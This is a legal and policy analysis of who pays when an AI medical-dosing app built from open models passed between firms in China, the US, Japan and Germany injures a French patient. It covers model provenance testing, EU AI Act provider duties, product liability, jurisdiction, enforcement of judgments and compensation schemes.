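Rerunning the test identifies the stage where something went wrong, but not what went wrong. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses training data attribution, a set of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. In a lawsuit, these methods could help to show that the American firm had trained on a faulty dosing table. They would require the firm's training data, however, and publishers seldom say even which datasets they used. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their datasets in the standard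 field.

### Records of descent

Before running these tests, the German firm has to know which models its own descends from. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses these entries to draw family trees in its analysis of 1.86 million models. It finds that related models share more traits than unrelated ones, and that model descriptions get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatic text. A warning about medical use could therefore easily be lost before a Chinese model reaches the German firm.

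*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that models that have gone through two or more rounds of changes account for 7 percent of downloads from Hugging Face. The Japanese merge, made from a fine-tuned version of a base model, would be one such model.

The parent model listed on a model's page is useful evidence because the uploader named it before anyone had a reason to argue about liability. But the listing is the uploader's own claim and may be inaccurate. An uploader can leave the field blank, name the wrong version, or rename a model to hide its origin, which creates missing or false links in the model's family tree.

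Licences are an even less reliable guide. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that they tend to shift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards copyleft, which obliges people to share their own versions on the same terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked the licences of 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the cases where a project used a model, the project's permissive licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence. *Don't Trust the Label* finds that only 4.2 percent of licences written specially for machine learning, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, are carried over from model to application.

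This could affect who pays. Suppose the Chinese firm's licence had forbidden unsupervised dosing advice, but the person in Japan published the merge under the MIT licence, so the German firm never saw the restriction. The Chinese firm could use its licence to show that it had tried to prevent this use, and the German firm could use the MIT licence to show that nobody had warned it. Neither licence would show which firm had caused the wrong dose.

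If the records are missing or false, an expert can compare the models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two sets of weights could have come from separate training runs. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain after fine-tuning. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open models with the same architecture, the test correctly identified every related pair. It gives the probability that two independently trained models would look so similar by chance, a form of evidence that courts know from DNA.

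When a firm offers its model only through an API, an outsider has to compare answers instead of weights. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested this approach on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. When their method identified one model as a descendant of another, it was right 90 to 95 percent of the time, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants. Accusations based on this test alone might be wrong more often if an expert checked one app against thousands of possible parents. The test's results may still be enough to persuade a judge to order a firm to disclose its weights, which would allow a more exact comparison.

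Proof of descent could stop a firm from denying that it had used the Chinese model, as Cursor might have done if users had not found references to Kimi. It would not establish fault, because every model in the medication case descends from that base whether or not the base caused the error. The expert would still have to test each stage.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues map the links between companies rather than between models. They started with 36 large model providers, ran automated searches for news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 onwards, and used a language model to extract who supplies, finances, owns or works with whom. The map draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 excluding those that appear only once or twice.

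Each entry links to its source, so a lawyer could use the map to find a press release in which an app company names its model supplier. The press release might serve as evidence, but the software-generated entry would carry little weight. The entry also would not show which version of a model an app was using on the day of an injury.

The map is also least complete where it matters most for the medication case. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals and that the map's coverage is best around the large providers. A firm that downloads free weights often makes no deal and issues no press release. The person in Japan would probably not appear, because the map records organisations, not individuals.

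## Whether courts and regulators can reach a firm in another country

Identifying the company that trained a model is not enough to bring it into court. Suppose the German firm's experts show that the wrong dose came from pretraining, and the Chinese firm ignores their letters. The French patient or a regulator then has to establish which country's law applies, which court or authority has power over the Chinese firm, and whether anyone will enforce the decision where the firm keeps its money.

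### Whose law applies

The AI Act covers foreign makers of general-purpose models, and it also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if people use the system's output in the EU, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A Boston company that ran the medication app on its own servers and emailed doses to French clinics would therefore have to comply.

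The European Commission treats a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the EU market if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others. It treats the first upload of a model to a public repository the same way. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider. On this reading, the Chinese firm became a provider when it published its weights, even if it had no European customers in mind. The person in Japan probably did not become a provider, because the Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity.

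Some makers supply a model only to customers outside the EU. If one of those customers builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market at that point and the maker as its provider. The customer becomes the provider instead only if the maker has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way" and the exclusion covers use inside other firms' products.

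| What the maker does | When the model reaches the EU market | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads it to a repository open to people in the EU | On upload | The maker |
| Supplies it to a customer abroad, who sells a product containing it in the EU | When the product goes on sale in the EU | The maker |
| Does the same, but clearly excludes the EU | When the product goes on sale in the EU | The firm that built the product |

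This rule gives every such model a provider, but not always one that can meet a provider's duties. A German firm that became the provider of an excluded model would have to document a training run it took no part in. The exemption for open models would probably not help, since the licence would exclude Europeans, as Llama 4's does. The maker can pass on these duties by adding one sentence to its licence. The most likely result is that careful European firms will avoid excluded models, while careless ones will use them anyway.

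In an injury claim, the court that hears the case chooses the applicable law under its own country's rules. Most EU courts use the Rome II Regulation of 2007. Its general rule, in Article 4, is that the law of the country where the damage occurs applies. Article 5 has a special list for defective products, which the court works through in order:

1. If the injured person and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law applies.
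2. Otherwise, the law of the injured person's home country applies, if the product was on sale there.
3. Failing that, the court looks to the country where the person acquired the product, if it was on sale there.
4. Failing that, it looks to the country where the damage occurred, on the same condition.

The last three rules do not apply if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that the product, or one of the same type, would be on sale in the country concerned. The law of the defendant's own country then applies. The court can also depart from the list if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

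France is one of a few EU countries that apply an older treaty instead, the 1973 Hague Convention on the Law Applicable to Products Liability. In the medication case, the result is the same. Because the patient lives in France and was injured there, French law governs unless the defendant could not have foreseen that its products would be commercially available in France.

The Chinese firm could argue that it never sold anything in France and had not heard of the app. The German firm cannot argue this, because it sold the app to a French clinic. But the Chinese firm published its weights worldwide, and if companies in France already sell products built on its models, the argument is unlikely to persuade a judge. The firm still has reason to try it, because under Chinese law the patient would lose the EU directive's presumptions, and perhaps strict liability too if the court followed the Hangzhou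 ruling that generative AI is a service.

### Which court or regulator has power

Only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models, so a foreign maker deals with one authority under those rules instead of one in each of the 27 member states. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and data protection and consumer authorities apply their own laws to the same products.

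The EU's main rules on where injury claims can be brought are in a 2012 regulation, Brussels I recast. An injured person can sue an EU company in its home country or in the place "where the harmful event occurred". The Court of Justice has long read this phrase to include both the place of the damage and the place of the event that caused it. In *Kainz v Pantherwerke* (2014), a case about a faulty bicycle, it held that when a defective product causes the damage, that event happens where the manufacturer made the product. The French patient can therefore sue the German firm in either country.

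Under the EU's Brussels I recast regulation, national law mostly determines whether a court can hear a claim against a defendant from outside the EU. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets a French citizen sue a foreigner in France even if the dispute has no other connection with the country, and the EU regulation extends this right to anyone domiciled in France. A French court could therefore also hear claims against the American and Chinese firms, although a judgment that rests only on Article 14 may be hard to enforce outside the EU.

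American courts must decide whether the defendant has enough contact with the state where the claimant sues. Three Supreme Court cases show how difficult this can be with foreign manufacturers.

In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), a motorcyclist who crashed in California blamed a burst tyre and sued the Taiwanese maker of the inner tube. That company sought repayment from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. The motorcyclist settled, so the only remaining dispute in the California court was over which of the two Asian companies should bear the loss. The Supreme Court held that it would be unreasonable to make Asahi defend itself in California. The justices split four to four on whether it was enough that Asahi knew its valves regularly reached California, or whether it also had to aim at that market, for example by advertising. A German app firm seeking repayment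 from a Chinese model maker in an American court would be in much the same position as the Taiwanese company.

*J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) concerned a New Jersey scrap-metal worker who lost four fingers in a British machine. The maker sold its machines through an American distributor and wanted customers anywhere in the country, but at most four machines had reached New Jersey. The Supreme Court ruled against the worker, though no majority agreed on the reasons.

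In *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the US Supreme Court let two lawsuits over car accidents proceed in Montana and Minnesota, where the accidents happened. Ford had first sold both cars in other states, but the Court allowed the lawsuits because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in Montana and Minnesota.

A maker that sells API access to customers across the United States resembles Ford. A maker that only posts free weights on a website is closer to the British company, since it welcomes users everywhere but doesn't target any particular state. If a firm does both, its paid sales could expose it to a claim over the free version, if a court thought the two were sufficiently related. Someone injured in New Jersey by a free model from a Chinese firm with no other presence in the United States might find that no American court has power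 over the firm.

### Enforcing a judgment abroad

A French judgment takes effect throughout the EU without a separate procedure to approve it. Elsewhere, the patient has to ask a local court to recognise it.

| Where the defendant's assets are | Route for a French judgment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Brussels I recast | Few grounds for refusal |
| United States | State law, often based on a uniform statute | The French court must have had jurisdiction by standards the American court accepts |
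| China | A 1987 treaty with France on judicial assistance | A Chinese court can refuse over jurisdiction or public policy |
| Japan | National law | Similar tests, plus proof that French courts would treat Japanese judgments alike |

The American requirement raises the question in *Nicastro* again. The American fine-tuner only published free weights, so a judge in its home state might decide that the fine-tuner had too little contact with France and refuse to enforce the judgment. The patient could avoid this by suing in that state instead, but the judge might then dismiss the case under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, because France was a more convenient place to hear it.

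A similar dispute followed a helicopter crash in China in 1994. The owners sued the manufacturer, Robinson Helicopter, in California. Robinson argued that the case belonged in China, lost the case in a Chinese court, and then resisted paying the judgment of about $6.5 million. A federal court in California enforced the Chinese judgment in 2009. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in a dispute over company shares, citing American courts' willingness to enforce Chinese judgments. So courts in each country can enforce the other's judgments, but a claimant could not count on this or expect it to be quick.

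The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is meant to make recognition of foreign judgments more predictable. It has applied in the EU, except Denmark, since September 2023, and in the United Kingdom since July 2025. It does not bind China or the United States, which signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it.

Even if both joined, the treaty would do little to help this patient. Under Article 5, a judgment about a physical injury qualifies if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The Chinese firm trained its model in China, so a French judgment against it would need another basis, such as the firm's consent to the French court's jurisdiction or a French branch whose activities gave rise to the claim.

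Getting evidence out of China is another obstacle. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations there from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts without official approval. The EU directive's presumption against defendants that withhold evidence partly offsets this. The patient might then win without seeing the training records, but would still have to collect the money.

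The most important factor is whether the firm has assets where a judgment can be enforced. Other EU countries have to enforce a French judgment, even one based on Article 14, so the patient could pursue a foreign maker's bank account in Ireland or the money its German customers owe it. But large companies may keep such assets in a separate subsidiary, which the judgment would not automatically cover.

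### European regulators and DeepSeek

Regulators find it harder to collect money abroad than injured people do, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines. But a regulator can threaten to cut off a foreign firm's access to the local market. Several European authorities have tried this with DeepSeek, which had no office in the EU.

Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It had also removed its app from Italian app stores. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected the claim that the GDPR did not apply, because people in Italy could still use the chatbot through its website. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the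 data of people in Italy immediately, and listed the lack of an EU representative among the company's violations.

Berlin's regulator asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app in Germany, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, under a procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act that leaves the decision to the platform. The app was still available in August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, and Google said it did not intend to remove it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this approach would make app stores judges of complex data protection disputes.

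DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in April 2025 because the company's chatbot did not clearly warn users that it could invent facts. DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered commitments, which the authority accepted that December. They include a permanent warning in Italian and another warning inside answers on medical, legal and financial subjects. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed the case without finding an infringement. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that DeepSeek paid no fine but could face one of up to €10 million if it breaks its commitments.

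DeepSeek also appointed a Vienna company as its EU data protection representative under pressure from the Greek authority, according to Pulse-Z's *Too much data, too little protection*. Berlin's commissioner replied that this did not solve the main problem, the lack of protection for data in China.

DeepSeek therefore complied with the demands that were easy to meet, for warnings and a representative, but resisted those that would have required it to change how its service worked. These are only a few cases from one company, but they fit what one would expect of a firm that wants European users and has few European assets to lose. They also all concerned DeepSeek's own chatbot, so none of the orders would have stopped a German company from running DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers.

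### Representatives for the authorities

One way to reach a foreign firm is to require it to appoint a local representative. Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years, and answers the authorities' questions. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the article's text.

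The representative must resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the Commission's AI Office why. This warns the Commission, but the Commission also loses its local contact when it most needs one. The representative does not have to pay the provider's fines.

The open-source exemption also waives this duty for models without systemic risk, so the Chinese firm could be a provider under EU law without having anyone in Europe for regulators to contact. The waiver saves small developers some money, but it also covers the makers that are hardest to reach by other means, since they may have no European customers, contracts or income.

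South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires a foreign AI company without a Korean office to appoint a representative in the country if it has more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in annual revenue, more than 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea. A company with high revenue may therefore need a representative even if it gives its model away, though a small company doing the same does not. If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the breach as the foreign company's own. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines in the first year. For a company of this size, the fine is much less of a threat than losing Korean customers.

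European authorities have begun to penalise firms for similar failures under the GDPR. In July 2026 Italy fined the American company behind Character.AI €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists the late appointment of an EU representative among several violations.

### Stand-ins who pay the injured person

An AI Act representative deals with regulators, whereas the EU's product liability directive makes local companies pay compensation if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The foreign manufacturer remains liable too. Article 8, in the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, sets out when each stand-in has to pay:

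| Stand-in | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Importer | Whenever the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Authorised representative | Whenever the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or ships goods for others | Only if the EU has no importer or representative |
| Distributor | Only if the injured person cannot identify any of the above or a manufacturer in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
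| Online platform selling to consumers | As for distributors, and only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product |

Under the directive, the patient can claim from either the importer or the representative. A guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, published by Conventus Law, ranks the importer ahead of the representative, but the directive contains no such ranking.

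The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer "in relation to specified tasks". Read literally, this includes a company that a Chinese model maker appoints under the AI Act to keep its documents. That company could owe a patient €1,000,000 because of a defect in a model it had no part in making. Bird & Bird's guide appears to limit the definition to representatives appointed under product safety law, but whether the AI Act counts as such a law is debatable. Until a court decides, anyone offering this service should consider the possible liability under the directive when setting a price.

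### Who imports a downloaded model

A file of model weights enters the EU without the customs declaration that helps to show who imported physical goods. The AI Act does not help, because its definition of an importer covers only AI systems, so nobody can be the importer of a model on its own.

The product liability directive defines an importer more broadly, as anyone who places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. Placing a product on the market means being the first to supply it there in the course of a commercial activity. Several parties in the medication case could fit this definition, but none fits it well.

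The Chinese firm is the obvious candidate for importer of its own base model. If uploading a model places it on the market, as the Commission states in its guidelines on the AI Act, the firm itself supplied the model to Europe. It would then be its own importer, and the patient would have nobody new to sue.

The repository that hosts the file might count as a distributor, since it makes the model available to people in the EU. Calling it an importer would be odd when the Commission regards the uploader as the provider. A file server also does not seem to be a fulfilment service, since the directive's list of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching was plainly written for parcels. The rule on platforms covers those where consumers conclude contracts with traders, and the German firm is not a consumer.

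The German firm is the strongest candidate for importer if it is the first to supply the merged weights commercially in Europe, inside its app. Importer status would add little for the patient, because the firm is already liable as the app's manufacturer. It would matter more if a German reseller had simply offered an American company's app to French clinics under the American company's name. The reseller would then be an importer, much like a seller of foreign physical goods, unless the American company had already sold the app in the EU itself.

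Finally, the clinic might download a foreign model and use it directly. It would not be supplying the model to anyone, so it would not be an importer, and there might be no other company in the EU to stand in for the maker.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill introduced in September 2025 by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court for carelessness or for a defective product. If the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account, section 302 would make the deployer, meaning the system's user, liable to the same extent as the developer. The deployer could then seek repayment, including its legal costs.

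Under the bill, a "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, whether for business or personal use. If the medication case had happened in Ohio and no court could reach the app's maker, the clinic could be liable for the whole loss even if it had not been careless. If the maker were in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the clinic from the case unless the clinic had substantially modified the app or deliberately misused it.

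The bill would also require foreign developers, before offering a product in the United States, to appoint an agent there to receive court papers. The developer must choose a permanent resident as its agent and register that person with the Attorney General, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*. A public registry would list the developers, according to BillTrack50.

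An agent makes it easier to deliver a lawsuit, which can otherwise take months in China, but receiving the papers doesn't by itself give a court power over the firm. The bill's new federal claim may do more to establish that power. Under an existing procedural rule, if no single state has jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, a federal court hearing a federal claim can consider the defendant's contacts with the whole country. The British company in *Nicastro*, which wanted customers throughout the United States, would have found it harder to avoid jurisdiction under that rule.

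Policy Soup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still showed the bill with the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Senator Blackburn's office has published a wider draft with matching sections on deployers and foreign agents, so these proposals may survive even if the bill lapses.

### Whether it is fair to make a stand-in pay

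An obvious objection is that stand-ins pay for harm they did not cause. A right to recover the money from the maker does little to solve this, because the stand-in often has to pay precisely when the maker is bankrupt or out of reach. If the patient cannot enforce a judgment in China, an Ohio clinic probably cannot either.

The case for stand-ins is the same as for making the app firm pay first. Unlike the patient, they had a choice. An importer can refuse to deal with an uninsured maker, or ask for a deposit before selling its product. Stand-ins also protect makers that can be sued. Without them, a foreign company that keeps all its assets abroad can undercut Mistral, which has to allow for the cost of European claims.

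This argument is convincing for a company that selects a foreign product and earns money by selling it, but weaker for a professional representative. Suppose a representative charges a model maker €2,000 a year. If the yearly chance of a €1,000,000 claim is one in a thousand, the representative's expected cost is €1,000 and its business can survive. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected cost is €10,000, five times the fee. The representative would have to raise its price, require the maker to buy insurance, or turn the maker away. Any of these might be a good result for a risky model, but small foreign developers with safe models could also struggle to find a representative, because outsiders cannot easily tell safe models from risky ones.

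The AI LEAD Act's rule is the hardest to defend, at least for small users. A ten-person clinic can ask whether a supplier has an American office, but it cannot assess whether the supplier will still be solvent in several years. A fairer rule would require foreign makers to carry insurance that pays injured people directly, and would hold the user liable only if there is no insurance. This would still leave out makers that publish free weights and have no reason to buy insurance.

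### Proposals for international compensation

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical medical chatbot that a firm in Southeast Asia builds on an American open model. The local firm's liability would be fairly clear, but the foreign model maker's would not. Tran argues for considering an international scheme, which could pay a harmed patient without first deciding which firm or country was responsible. Tran draws on existing arrangements for vaccines, nuclear power, financial crises and the environment, but proposes no particular design for AI.

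The nuclear treaties come closest to settling all the questions in a cross-border claim. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions of the 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable even if it was not at fault, and its suppliers generally are not liable. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear the claims, and the other member countries enforce their judgments. Some countries also belong to a later treaty under which governments contribute to a shared fund for large accidents.

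Compensation for vaccine injuries is a simpler model. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a no-fault programme covered people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from vaccines supplied through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. A small levy on each dose paid for it at first. Claimants had to show a link between the vaccine and their injury but did not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless.

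The nuclear and vaccine systems both rely on knowing who is taking part. Governments license every nuclear plant, and health agencies counted the vaccine doses. Nobody licenses the millions of models on public repositories, and a levy on sales would raise nothing from free ones. Tran also questions whether public money should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Tran expects rivalry between governments over AI to hinder any agreement.

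Tran's classification of risks suggests that a shared fund would be most useful for catastrophes that exceed what insurers can pay. Private insurers are best at handling harm with an identifiable victim and a measurable loss, such as the French patient's, although Tran warns that differences between countries' laws and insurance markets make even this harder across borders. A fund for catastrophes alone would not compensate this patient, but it would have fewer claims to assess and could collect contributions from a small number of large developers.

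## One case across five countries, with its gaps and double coverage

A court would need dates and test results to decide who is responsible for the French patient's injury. Suppose the Chinese firm publishes its base model on 10 December 2026. The model has 70 billion weights and took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Over the next few weeks, the American company fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of medical text and publishes the result, the person in Japan uploads the merge, and the German firm puts its app on sale. In March 2027 the patient takes the wrong dose, and the injury costs them €1,000,000. This schedule is unusually fast, but it brings every version under the new product liability directive.

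Suppose an expert later asks each version about the same 1,000 invented patients with weak kidneys. The base model gets 20 doses wrong, the American version 300, the merged model 160 and the finished app 165. Most of the errors therefore come from the American fine-tuning. Merging with a more accurate model roughly halved them, and the German firm sold the app without noticing the errors that remained.

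### The case with free open weights

The Chinese firm became a provider under the AI Act when it uploaded the weights. The July 2026 amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. But this model is free, open and below the systemic risk threshold, so the firm needed only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. It is probably not liable to the patient. Two wrong doses in a hundred may not make a general model defective, and the expert's results would help the firm prove that the serious fault arose later.

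The American company used about 1/50,000 of the computing that would have made it a provider, so it had no duties under the Act. Whether it owes compensation depends on why it published the model. If the free release helped it sell medical software, it is probably liable alongside the German firm. If the release was pure research, the directive does not apply to it.

The directive does not cover the volunteer in Japan either. The patient could still argue under ordinary French law that the volunteer was careless, but would have to show that a careful hobbyist would have tested kidney doses, and then collect any damages from one person in Japan.

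These three parties owed little to their own governments. China's rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties.

The German firm had the heaviest duties, and they came from an older law, a 2017 EU regulation. An app that recommends doses for individual patients is probably a medical device under that regulation, so the firm had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and probably needed a certificate from an outside body. Certification usually takes many months, so a firm that launched within weeks has almost certainly skipped it. The firm is strictly liable for the whole €1,000,000.

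The clinic had to treat the patient with ordinary professional care. Its staff had the kidney results but did not check the dose against the drug's leaflet, so a court would probably find the clinic at fault. If the clinic were a public hospital, the patient might not need to prove fault, because French administrative courts have held public hospitals liable for defective medical equipment since 2003.

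| Party | Main duties in March 2027 | Must it compensate the patient? | Can the patient reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model maker, China | Copyright policy, summary of training data | Probably not | A French court can hear the claim, but collecting in China is uncertain |
| Fine-tuner, United States | None under the AI Act | Yes, if its release was commercial | A French court can hear the claim, but an American court might not enforce the judgment |
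| Person who merges, Japan | None | Only if careless | Only if somebody can identify them, and they may have little money |
| App seller, Germany | Medical device rules | Yes, for the whole loss | Yes |
| Clinic, France | Professional care | Yes, if its staff should have checked the dose | Yes |

The patient will therefore probably sue the German firm and the clinic, and the German firm or its insurer will pay most or all of the loss at first. National law may let the firm recover part of the money from the clinic, and the firm can also seek a share from the American company.

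French law could still complicate the claim. In September, Baird (2026) found no published French text implementing the directive, although the justice ministry had sent a draft to the Paris Bar in January. In a report for the Bar, *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*, Kowalski (2026) warned that the draft did not expressly make makers of software components liable. The patient would probably lose little from this omission, because the French Civil Code already makes component makers liable together with the firm that builds the component into a product. But a clear rule on software would make it harder for the American company to argue that weights are not a component.

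### The case with a paid API

Now suppose the Chinese firm keeps its weights and sells access through an API. The American company fine-tunes the model through the same service and sells the customised version to the German firm. Nobody in Japan can merge it with a sounder model, because the weights never leave the maker's servers. Without that merge to reduce the fault, the app gets about 305 doses wrong instead of 165.

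| Question | Free open weights | Paid API |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Chinese firm have to document its model? | Mostly not | Yes |
| Does it need an EU representative? | No | Yes |
| Does it answer for the American fine-tuning? | Probably not | Probably |
| Who can stop the faulty model? | The German firm, in its own app only | The Chinese firm, for every customer |
| Can an expert test the same version later? | Yes, from any saved copy | Only if the maker kept it |
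| Does the German firm have a contract with its supplier? | No, only a public licence | Yes, probably with a cap on claims |

Responsibility for the American fine-tuning changes in the API version because the Chinese firm runs it on its own machines at the customer's request. This gives the firm about as much control as a manufacturer can have. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) makes a manufacturer liable for defects caused by a substantial modification within its control. The firm might therefore be liable for defects caused by training data that it did not choose and may never have read.

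The Chinese firm would have a weak defence if it argued that it sold a service. The directive does not normally cover services, but it does cover cloud software. It also treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product cannot work without it and the product's manufacturer agreed to connect it. The firm would have a better defence if it blamed the app's design for the missing kidney check.

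Modifying the product would no longer make the American company a manufacturer. That rule applies only if the change was outside the original manufacturer's control, and here it was not. The company would probably still be a manufacturer because it developed the medical version and sold it under its own name.

The German firm and the clinic owe the patient the same in either version. With the API, the patient can sue another company, which has European revenue and a representative who may also be liable. The German firm gains a contract with the American company, but it cannot test the weights or stop the maker from replacing the model.

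### Where nobody answers

Most gaps in the rules leave the German firm or the authorities worse off, but the patient can still claim compensation. The patient will have real difficulty getting it if the app is too old to be covered by the new directive, if the German firm cannot pay, or if no European company sold the product.

The American fine-tuning exposes a gap in documentation. In the API version, the Chinese firm must keep its documents up to date, and they might accurately state that the base model gets 2 percent of such doses wrong. After fine-tuning, the figure is 30 percent, but the AI Act does not require anyone to record the change because the American company is not a provider. A German engineer could therefore read an accurate document and be badly misled about the model in the app. The American company could prevent this cheaply by repeating the maker's tests and publishing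 the new results.

If the person in Japan uses an anonymous account, the patient loses little, because the directive already exempts the person in Japan. The German firm loses more, because it cannot ask anyone which version of the American model went into the merge, or whether anyone tested it. If the merging itself caused the fault, the firm might have no one to share the loss with.

Because the Chinese firm released its model for free, it doesn't have to appoint an EU representative, so the Commission has no local contact and the patient has no representative they might be able to sue in the firm's place. If the EU based this duty on users and revenue, as South Korea does, it could cover widely used free models without burdening every small developer.

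High-risk duties under the AI Act do not yet apply to the German firm or the clinic. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, five months after the injury, so the postponement to August 2028 lengthened this gap by a year but did not create it.

The delay also affects compensation. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks logging that safety law requires. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have such logging, but not yet in March 2027. If the German firm kept no logs, the patient could not rely on the Act for this presumption, and nobody could check what the clinic had entered.

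The app's release date could matter more than any of this. Had the German firm launched on 1 December 2026, the claim would fall under the 1985 directive. The patient would lose the new disclosure orders and presumptions, and might have to persuade the court that software sold on its own is a product. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Under the directive itself, an update does so only if the change is substantial. Replacing the app's model in January might qualify, but correcting a spelling mistake would not.

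The model and the app can also have different release dates. If the Chinese firm published its weights in September 2026 and the German firm launched the app in January 2027, the new directive would cover the app. The Chinese firm could argue that the old rules still apply to its model because it was released earlier. The patient could reply that the claim concerns the app, and that the model is only a component of it. The directive does not specify which date counts. Many apps launched in 2027 will contain older models, so courts may have to decide this fairly soon.

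Even if all its other requirements are met, the directive does not cover the clinic's lost income, or the money lost by a second patient who paid for an unsuitable drug but never took it.

The French draft may have narrowed the covered losses further. According to Kowalski, it did not expressly mention medically recognised psychological harm or the destruction of private data, both of which the directive covers. French courts may already compensate psychological harm more broadly than the directive requires, so leaving out data is probably the more serious omission.

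Being unable to enforce a judgment matters most if the German firm is bankrupt and uninsured. The patient could then claim from the clinic only if it was at fault. Otherwise the patient might hold a French judgment for €1,000,000 against an American company and be unable to collect it. France's public fund for medical accidents, ONIAM, may help after some serious injuries, including where a liable party has no insurance. It would not help someone who downloaded the merged model and asked it for advice at home.

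### Where several parties answer for the same thing

Small changes to the case make several parties responsible for the same model or the same loss. If the Chinese firm's licence clearly excluded the EU and the German firm used the model anyway, the German firm would be the provider of both the model and the app. It would have to prepare information about the model for firms that build on it, even if no other firm did. It would also answer to the Commission for the model and to national authorities for the app.

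The 2026 amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed putting the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the model. The proposal excluded products such as medical devices, so the German firm would still have had more than one regulator. Using one set of documents for both authorities would save work without weakening either authority's checks.

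Two firms may also have to assess the same systemic risks. Suppose the base model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the American company used another 7 × 10^24 to train it further. That is just over a third of the original, so both firms would be providers of models with systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider and the modifier may both need to comply. Repeating the safety tests is worthwhile because fine-tuning can destroy safeguards that worked in the original, but writing two assessments from scratch is less useful. If the Chinese firm agreed to share its results, the American company could start from those and report what had changed.

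Overlapping liability is more useful to the patient. If the American company had made the app itself and a German reseller had imported it, both would be liable for the same defect. The patient could collect only once, but could collect from the reseller without enforcing a judgment in America. However, the American company and the reseller might each insure against the same €1,000,000 injury. Neither insurer could know in advance which of them would pay, so the two premiums together might be higher than the cost of a single policy covering the risk.

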